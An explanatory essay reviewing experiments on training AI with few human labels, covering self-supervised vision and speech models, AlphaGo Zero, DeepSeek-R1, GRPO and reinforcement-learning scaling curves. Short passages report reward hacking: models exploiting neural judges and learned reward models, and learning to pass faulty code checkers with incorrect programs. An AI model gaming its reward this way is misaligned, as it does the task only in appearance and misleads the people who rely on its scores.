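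Speech offers a similar test, since recordings are plentiful and transcripts are expensive. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues pre-trained a model on 53,200 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. The method hides about half of each recording, and the model has to pick the real sound for each gap from a set with 100 wrong ones. They then trained it on 48 transcribed recordings, which totaled ten minutes of speech.

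With 10 minutes of transcripts, wav2vec 2.0 got 4.8% of words wrong on clean recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. An older system that learned from 100 hours of transcripts got 5.8% and 18.6% wrong. With all 960 hours of transcripts in the dataset, wav2vec 2.0's error rates fell to 1.8% and 3.3%. Pre-training on the audiobooks took 5.2 days on 128 graphics processors (GPUs).

The system relied on more human input than the ten minutes of transcribed recordings. Baevski and colleagues chose their settings by testing on other transcribed recordings, and they used a separate language model, trained on text, to help turn sounds into words. For a smaller version of the system, replacing a simple language model with a better one cut the error rate on clean speech from 9.1% to 6.9%.

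Their results also show that labels were still the most valuable input when the system had only ten minutes of transcripts, even though it needed very few of them. With those transcripts and 960 hours of unlabelled speech, the large model had an error rate of 6.8% on clean recordings. Using 55 times as much unlabelled speech, with 2.3 times the GPU time, reduced this to 4.8%. Adding 50 minutes of transcripts instead, which are cheap to produce, reduced it to 3.9%, and doing both reduced it to 2.9%.

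### DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2

By 2025, image models trained without labels were close to the best supervised ones. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion parameters at Meta. They automatically selected their main collection of 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images. The final training run took 61,440 GPU hours, or ten days on 256 GPUs. They estimated that the whole project, including experiments, took roughly 9 million GPU hours, nearly 150 times as much.

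They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on ImageNet's labels. The classifier's first guess was right 88.4% of the time. The best competing supervised model, Google's ViT-22B, scored 89.5% after training on 3 to 4 billion images that Google had labelled partly automatically. On ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult photo set, DINOv3 scored 79.0% and ViT-22B scored 74.3%. Siméoni and colleagues warn that the evaluation methods differed slightly, so small differences mean little.

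The DINOv3 paper also compares smaller networks of the same design, one set trained with labels on a larger version of ImageNet and the other trained to imitate DINOv3. At the largest size and the lower of two image resolutions, the supervised network was slightly better at recognising ordinary ImageNet pictures (89.6% against 88.9%) but worse on ObjectNet (55.0% against 59.3%). It was much worse at marking which object each part of a picture belongs to, scoring 33.3 points against 47.8. DINOv3 was trained on far more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

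More computing alone would not have produced this model, because the training method limited how well it could mark objects. As training went on, the model kept getting better at recognizing whole pictures, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at marking objects and eventually dropped below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a new training objective that keeps the similarities between parts of a picture close to those in an earlier version of the network.

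*V-JEPA 2*, also from Meta, applies LeCun's preferred design to video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hid parts of each clip and trained a network to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts. They used over a million hours of video and a million images, and their largest network had about a billion parameters. Training it entirely on long, high-resolution clips would have taken about 60 GPU-years. Starting with short, low-resolution clips cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven GPU-years.

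Researchers froze the V-JEPA 2 network and trained small classifiers on labelled videos. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%. The best rival tested the same way, which was trained mainly on videos paired with text, scored 69.7%. Epic-Kitchens-100 tests predictions of what a cook will do one second later. V-JEPA 2's top five predictions included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. A supervised system built for the task scored 25.8%, and the previous best was 27.6%.

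Assran and colleagues also measured how much each added input raised the average score on six tests. Increasing the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million added 1.0 point, making the network three times as large added 1.5, and training nearly three times as long added 0.8. These gains are all small, so none of the inputs looks like a bottleneck.

Work on these methods has continued in 2026. V-JEPA 2.1 adds a training signal for every small patch of the video and at several depths of the network, and *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to make video pre-training efficient without the usual heuristics. *OmniRAS* (2026), a paper on models for robot-assisted surgery, continues V-JEPA 2.1's training on surgical video and notes that in this kind of training, the loss can fall without the network becoming more useful. To know whether training is working, researchers therefore need tests on real tasks,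 which usually require labels. Labels may also be needed to specify the task. *Person Re-ID in 2025*, which covers systems that recognise the same person in different camera pictures, points out that DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, never learns which pictures show the same person. Developers must either rely on general visual similarity or train DINOv2 further for the task.

### What took the place of labels

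The table compares the number of labels each system used with the number a supervised system used. For DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, it counts only the labels used to train the final classifier.

| System and test | Labels used | Rival's labels | Unlabelled data | Pre-training compute | Score against rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CoQA | None | Over 100,000 questions and answers | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81.5 to 90.7 |
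| SimCLR, ImageNet (five guesses) | About 12,800 | 1.28 million (AlexNet) | 1.28 million images | 15 hours on 128 cores for the standard network, more for the wide one | 85.8% to 81.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, clean speech (word errors) | 10 minutes | 100 hours | 53,200 hours | 128 GPUs for 5.2 days | 4.8% to 5.8% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet (one guess) | 1.28 million | The same, plus 3 to 4 billion | 1.7 billion images | 61,440 GPU hours | 88.4% to 89.5% |
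| V-JEPA 2, Epic-Kitchens-100 | The full training set | The full training set | Over 1 million hours of video | About 7 GPU-years | 39.7% to 25.8% |

SimCLR reduced the amount of labeled data needed by a factor of 100, and wav2vec 2.0 by a factor of 600, but training came to use more data and more hardware. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for less than a week, while DINOv3 trained on 256 much faster ones for ten days. This counts against the narrow claim that the need for human supervision limits progress, and gives some support to the claim that computing power does.

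However, compute rose mostly because researchers wanted better results. Training without labels does not always use more energy than training with them. MetaCLIP, a model that learned from images with human captions, took 368,640 hours on an older type of GPU. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that this used 160 megawatt-hours of electricity. DINOv3 used 47, which is less than MetaCLIP but about five times the 9.7 used by its predecessor, DINOv2.

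### Is the supervision only hidden?

One objection to all these results is that people produced the data. GPT-2 could attempt a summary after "TL;DR:" because people on the internet write summaries after it. On this view, developers still rely on human answers, but they now collect ones that people had already given for free instead of paying for them.

For text, the objection is largely right, because people wrote the targets and helped select them. GPT-2's training data came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. For GPT-3, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, partly with a filter trained to prefer pages similar to trusted collections such as GPT-2's. The GPT experiments therefore refute the claim about human supervision only in the narrow sense, where supervision means answers made for training. If the claim is true in the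 broad sense, which also counts writing and selecting the text, the amount of human text still unused matters a great deal.

Images are a harder case for the objection. A person chooses what to photograph and which pictures to post, but the training target is another view of the same scene, and nobody wrote it. The human contribution is mainly selection, and researchers can measure how much selection is worth. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different versions of their Instagram pool for a fifth of the usual number of steps:

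| Training images | ImageNet | iNaturalist (species) | Finding landmarks in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced automatically by visual similarity | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Chosen for similarity to existing research datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection added only 2.4 points on ImageNet but 17 on species and 23 on landmarks. Automatic balancing, which needs no research dataset as a guide, recovered about two thirds of the gain on species and nearly all of it on landmarks. However, it used DINOv2 to judge which pictures were similar, and DINOv2 had learned from selected images. The final mixture also includes ImageNet's pictures, without their labels. They supplied 10% of the training batches, so in the full run the network saw each of them about 320 times if all batches were the same size. Human selection therefore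 helps, but the network reaches most of its performance without it.

The objection would fail if a model trained on recordings that nobody composed or selected did about as well as one trained on pictures that people chose. Siméoni and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a second DINOv3 on 493 million images sampled at random from a commercial satellite archive. It averaged 81.1 on six tests of classifying satellite images, against 81.6 for the model trained on web pictures, and 75.0 against 75.9 on six tests of marking areas within such images. When estimating the height of trees in France, it had an average error of 2.02 metres, compared with 2.17 for the web model and 2.42 for the previous best. Images that nobody composed were thus about as useful for training as pictures that people chose, at least for satellite-image tasks, which are far narrower than general AI.

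Video weakens the objection further, because the prediction target is often a physical event. If someone lets go of a cup, gravity determines the next frame. V-JEPA 2's results fit this. On Something-Something v2, where movement matters, it scored 77.3%, while an image model trained on captions scored 55.4%. On ImageNet, where the names of things matter, the best caption-trained model scored 88.0% and V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%. Captions apparently help a model learn the categories people use, while raw video can teach it about motion without any text.

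V-JEPA 2 still isn't a clean test, because people filmed and edited the videos. Nearly half of the training samples came from ImageNet and two video collections that researchers had built for labelled training, although those sources make up less than a tenth of the dataset. Assran and colleagues also selected YouTube scenes that resembled the training videos of four labelled datasets, and they used all four in their tests. But when they trained a smaller network on unselected YouTube scenes, its average score was only 1.4 points lower. A stronger test would use continuous footage from cameras that nobody aims, and measure a wide range of skills. If a model trained that way matched V-JEPA 2, the broad claim would no longer hold for learning about the physical world. It could still hold for law or medicine, where much of what a model must learn exists only because people wrote it down.

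## Experiments on learning by trial and error instead of human answers

Reinforcement learning can avoid depending on existing human writing, because the model produces its own data by making attempts. If this works without any human examples, progress can happen without human supervision, even in the broad sense.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The cleanest test is Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. DeepMind first built a champion-level program using human games, then built another without them.

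Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the first program, AlphaGo. Its training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the moves of strong players on an online server, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. After three weeks on 50 GPUs, it predicted the human move 57% of the time.
2. The network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. After a day, it won more than 80% of its games against the stage 1 network.
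3. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. Its data came from more than 30 million further games of self-play, with one position taken from each.

The moves people played on the server count as human supervision only in the broad sense, because the players weren't making training data. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

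In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random parameters and used a single network, which gives each possible move a probability *p* and estimates the likely result *v*. Training repeated a loop:

1. In each position, the program looks ahead with 1,600 simulations guided by the network. This search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than *p*.
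2. The program picks a move according to π and plays on to the end, where the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training moves *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
4. The improved network guides the next searches, which become stronger.

The loss is

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term gets around the problem that a win or a loss carries at most one bit. The search supplies a target for every move, so a game of 150 moves provides 150 of them as well as the final result, and all of them come from computation.

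DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, and the two runs are easy to confuse:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the 100-game match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master was a stronger program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

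The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When DeepMind trained old and new designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The version trained for 40 days was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, and better network design could account for most of that.

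In a fairer test, DeepMind trained two copies of the new design, one to predict the human moves from the online server and the other by self-play. The copy trained on human games played better at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught copy became the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against Master, which had the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games. Master also used some handcrafted features, so the human games may not be the only reason it lost.

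With self-play, DeepMind in effect replaced 160,000 human games with a lot of computing. One search took about 0.4 seconds, so at roughly 150 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of the first run add up to about nine years of searching. DeepMind fitted this into three days by playing many games at once. The four specialised chips often mentioned in connection with AlphaGo Zero are the ones it used to play a match, not to generate these games.

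### Why it worked for Go

AlphaGo Zero still needed some human knowledge, which Silver and colleagues list. They gave it the exact rules, which also served as a simulator, because the rules determine what the board looks like after any sequence of moves. They built in the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. They also chose a scoring system that gives a definite result for any final position. The scoring that people normally use can leave the result unclear if a game stops before the players have settled who owns which parts of the board.

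Self-play also gives a program useful feedback from its first game, because even two players who move at random produce a winner. As the program improves, its opponent improves too, so each side still wins about half the time, which is the rate at which a result carries the most information. By contrast, a beginner given a hard maths problem will fail every time, so it gets no such feedback.

The method transferred easily to similar games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that DeepMind applied to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Most jobs have no exact rules and no agreed score, so the Go result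 shows that human examples are sometimes unnecessary, but not how often.

### How GRPO works

Maths and programming come closest to Go in how certain the result is, because a program can check the answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this with training a chatbot to write the way people prefer, where the reward is subjective.

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 models. For each problem, it works as follows:

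1. The model writes a group of attempts.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward *r*, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program computes each attempt's advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / spread, where the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) are those of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

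Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

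The choice of problems therefore matters a lot. Wachi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training worked best on problems that the model solved about half the time. In Go, self-play automatically keeps the success rate near half, but developers of language models have to find problems of suitable difficulty.

GRPO also limits how much training changes the model. It stops rewarding a change once an attempt has become much more or much less likely than when the model wrote it, and it penalises the model for becoming too different from a reference copy of itself.

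PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the supplement to DeepSeek's article in *Nature*, explains that the company avoided this because the second model is usually about as large as the first, and because the reward is hard to predict when later steps in a long solution may reverse earlier ones. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less computing.

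### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. They suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

DeepSeek pre-trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by comparing final answers with the correct ones or running code on test cases, and the format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because in large training runs models tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task well. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with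 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step.

The main test was the 2024 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, whose answers are easy to check because they are whole numbers. R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% before training to 77.9% after it. The 77.9% figure comes from the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*; the first preprint gave 71.0%. The score was 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and only its most common answer counted. All the scores after training are well above the average for human contestants.

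During training, R1-Zero's solutions became longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, though nobody had shown it examples of this. Part of the improvement came from letting it write more. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the length of the solutions and the score jumped.

This is strong evidence against the narrow claim about human supervision, because mathematical reasoning improved greatly without the worked solutions that people would once have written for training. People or existing datasets still had to supply the problems and a short label or set of tests for each.

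Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, R1-Zero started from a model trained on a large part of what people have put online. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, the pre-training data contained a great deal of maths and code, including worked reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek also noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it had not added them deliberately. R1-Zero therefore does little to weaken the broad claim.

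### Where examples came back

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, and training on problems with checkable answers had done little for its writing or its answers to open questions. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company brought supervised examples back. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the order of the stages:

1. Supervised training on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
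2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. More supervised training, on a mixture of reasoning and other material such as writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added R1, puts this at about 800,000 samples. The reasoning samples were the best of the model's own attempts.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable problems with general requests.

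For general requests, no program can check the answer, so DeepSeek trained two more models to provide the reward. The first scored helpfulness and learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek's V3 model had picked the better answer in each pair, judging each pair four times to reduce bias. The second scored safety and learned from 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit them.

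On the same maths contest, R1 scored 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9%, according to a Nature Asia press release, a difference of about half a problem on a 30-problem test. The supervised examples apparently did little for mathematics, but they made the model readable and useful for other things. The one-language reward slightly lowered performance. Many of the examples came from models, so bringing back supervised learning in R1 didn't necessarily require DeepSeek to go back to paying people for hundreds of thousands of answers.

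### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A harder question is whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. If it only makes the model more reliable at using what it learned in pre-training, human text still limits what the model can do.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

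pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. A high pass@256 therefore shows that the model can produce a solution, even if it rarely does.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models, and versions of them trained by reinforcement learning, on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Given enough attempts, the base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

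Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 95% but lowers B to zero, because successes on B were too rare to be reinforced. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

DeepMind had seen something similar in 2016. AlphaGo's stage 2 network, trained by reinforcement learning, easily beat the one trained only on human moves, but the human-trained network was better at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

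Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected to the measure. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and with enough attempts it probably will. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even at 1,024 attempts. The result depends on the judge, which can make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had also checked some reasoning by hand, and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of the hardest problems they examined.

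*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, suggests that earlier experiments stopped too soon. It describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weakest. On several maths tests, where the starting model was already strong, the range stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a plain base model.

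Papers from 2026 still disagree about whether training gives models new strategies. Wachi and colleagues cite three 2025 studies, including Yue and colleagues', as showing that training mainly makes models more efficient on problems they could already solve. Morris and colleagues found that most of a gain in maths can fit into 26 bytes, which also favours this view. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues and others as evidence that training can produce new strategies.

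The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Pass@*k* cannot distinguish a rare ability from a missing one unless *k* is very large, and a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is useless to anyone who cannot check them all. Making that solution appear nine times out of ten is real progress, even if the model could already produce it occasionally. Reinforcement learning can clearly go beyond its starting point in principle. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and discovered opening sequences that human players had not known. However, it had a search that improved on the network's own suggestions, and it played a game in which even a beginner could earn rewards. Language models mostly learn from what their base model writes, so the base model limits what they can discover unless training is long and includes some problems that are only just too hard.

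### One example and random rewards

If trial-and-error training mostly brings out what a model already has, it should need very little data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems gave the same score. The answer stored for the single problem was even slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7.

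Wang and colleagues estimated that 8.6 of the 37.6 points were left after accounting for the model learning to present its answers in the required format, so most of the gain did not come from better mathematics. A gain of 8.6 points from one problem is still surprising, but it is much smaller than the headline figure.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues went further and removed the correct answer altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the improvement on the same 500 problems:

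| What earned a reward | Improvement, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's tendency to write code while reasoning. It can't run the code, but its answers are more often right when it writes some. Training raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to over 90%. Random rewards can do this because GRPO's limit on how far a probability may move in one update is not perfectly balanced, and tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Models from other families, such as Llama and the open model OLMo, gained little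 from random rewards or got worse.

Memorization may also explain the Qwen results. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH500. The model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests that the test was in its pre-training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, only correct rewards improved its performance.

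These experiments show that a small improvement in a Qwen model's maths score is poor evidence of learning. They also support the narrower part of the case against a label bottleneck, since developers needed almost no labels to bring out the models' skill at maths. But the models had acquired that skill in pre-training, from mathematics that people had written. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is much harder to explain this way, because the gain was larger, the contest was harder, and the model also improved at programming and science.

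### Problems that a model sets itself

R1-Zero needed no worked solutions, but it did need problems and their answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without these too. A single model both sets and solves problems about short computer programs, of three kinds:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
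- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

Running the program shows whether an answer is right, so nobody has to supply one. The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If its average success rate on a problem it has set is *s*, it earns 1 − *s* for setting that problem, or nothing if it always or never solves it. For example, a problem it solves one time in four earns 0.75. This encourages the model to set problems that are hard but possible, which partly serves the same purpose in programming as an equally strong opponent in Go.

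Training started from one program that returns its input unchanged. A model with 7 billion parameters, pre-trained on code, improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests by 10.2 points, to 50.4%. This was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. Its maths scores rose by 15.2 points, although this training used only programs. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion, but a Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2.

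For programming, this removes the human-written problems and answers as well as the worked solutions. The "zero" in the title refers only to post-training, since the model had already learned from a lot of human code and text. The difference between Qwen and Llama again suggests that pre-training matters a lot. People also chose the three kinds of problem and supplied the programming language, which has the same role here as the rules in Go.

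### When the checker is wrong

Training that relies less on worked solutions depends more on the check that replaces them. Zheng and colleagues examined a common shortcut in programming, comparing a program's output with a stored output character by character. Many problems, such as "print any valid sequence", have more than one right answer or need some tolerance for rounding. They had a language model sort 34,757 programming problems and found that 14.57% were unsuitable for exact comparison. On those problems, exact comparison rejected 59% of the known-correct reference solutions.

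They then had a language model write a separate checking program for each unsuitable problem, and trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Training on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed exact comparison raised the model's score on a programming test from 25.1% to 27.2% with exact comparison and to 33.2% with the new checkers. With the full set of 26,000 training problems, few of which needed a special checker, the new checkers led by only one point (38.2% against 37.2%).

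Language models wrote these checkers, so even part of the checking can be automated. When judged against human-written checkers on 27 difficult problems, the checkers from four language models accepted 90% to 96% of correct programs but also 12% to 16% of incorrect ones. A model trained with such checkers will tend to find incorrect programs that they accept.

Other tasks are harder to check. According to the Nature Asia release, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that R1 had improved little on some software engineering tasks and called for work on more reliable rewards. People still build many of the simulated settings and grading schemes for these tasks, and the cost of that labour may matter more than the cost of labels.

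## Experiments on how reinforcement learning improves with more computing power

Like self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning can reduce the need for human answers by using more computing. The largest training run described below used only about 52,000 maths problems with stored answers, but it took 100,000 GPU hours. The claim about computing power depends mainly on how much each extra GPU hour improves performance.

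### A curve fitted to 100,000 GPU hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with more computing power. Most of their experiments used a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first gave it some supervised training on worked reasoning, then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems that a program could mark. The model usually generated 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 14,000 tokens per attempt. In a run on 80 GPUs, 64 were used only to generate attempts, and the other 16 adjusted the parameters.

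Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*K*/*C*)ᴮ)

*C* is the compute used so far, *R* is the pass rate and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. *K* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. *K* and *B* describe efficiency, because they affect how soon the model nears the ceiling but not the ceiling itself.

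For the largest run, the fitted values were *A* = 0.645, *B* = 1.70 and *K* = 10,909 GPU hours. Putting them into the formula gives:

| GPU hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

The first 25,000 hours produced 80% of the gain, and the next 75,000 produced another 17%. If the curve holds, a further 900,000 hours would raise the pass rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

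Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed it closely. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, fitted to the same first half, predicted that the model would eventually pass every problem, but the model's pass rate was levelling off near 65%.

### What raised the ceiling

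The ceiling belongs to a particular combination of model, data and training method. Changing one of these can move it:

| Setting | Ceiling | GPU hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

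Longer attempts and larger batches raised the performance ceiling, but the model took more than four times as long to get halfway there. A developer with a small budget would therefore have preferred shorter attempts and smaller batches, which turn out worse in the long run. The larger model had the highest ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

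Some changes required almost no extra computing power. The GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that adjust parameters run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the network's last layer more precisely reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Switching to CISPO, a newer loss (the formula that turns rewards into adjustments), also raised the ceiling considerably. CISPO caps the weight of tokens whose probability has moved too far in one update, whereas GRPO stops learning from them.

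Other choices mostly changed efficiency. In a method called PipelineRL, the GPUs that generate attempts receive new parameters as soon as they are ready, even mid-attempt. This reduces idle time, so the model approaches a similar ceiling sooner. Different ways of averaging the loss and scaling the advantages also had little effect on the ceiling.

The two kinds of choice are not sharply divided, however. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly all the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other, even when that choice was the more precise arithmetic or the new loss. Several of the improvements apparently fix overlapping problems, so each matters less once the others are in place.

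The main limit of such curves is that they show the returns to compute within one recipe and cannot be used to predict what an untried recipe would do. Before the precision fix, a good forecast would have put the ceiling at 0.52, and it would have been correct for that recipe. More GPUs could not have taken the model to 0.61, but a small software change did, so methods were the limiting factor in this case.

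### How well the forecasts travel

Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on maths, and fitted their curves to results on problems of the same kind as the training problems. They also trained a model on maths and code together, and both pass rates followed S-shaped curves. The curve for code was much less steep (*B* was 1.09, compared with 2.05 for maths), so going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute for code and about 4 times as much for maths.

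Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained Qwen3-14B once on 48,000 maths problems and once with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. Forecasts for maths tests were good, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

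The middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight, so the two formulas can fit the same early data equally well but give completely different predictions about the ceiling. Doubling the compute is often not enough to tell them apart. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also cites Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, whose training scores rose by a steady amount each time the number of reinforcement learning steps was multiplied by the same factor, so the model had apparently not reached its ceiling, if it had one.

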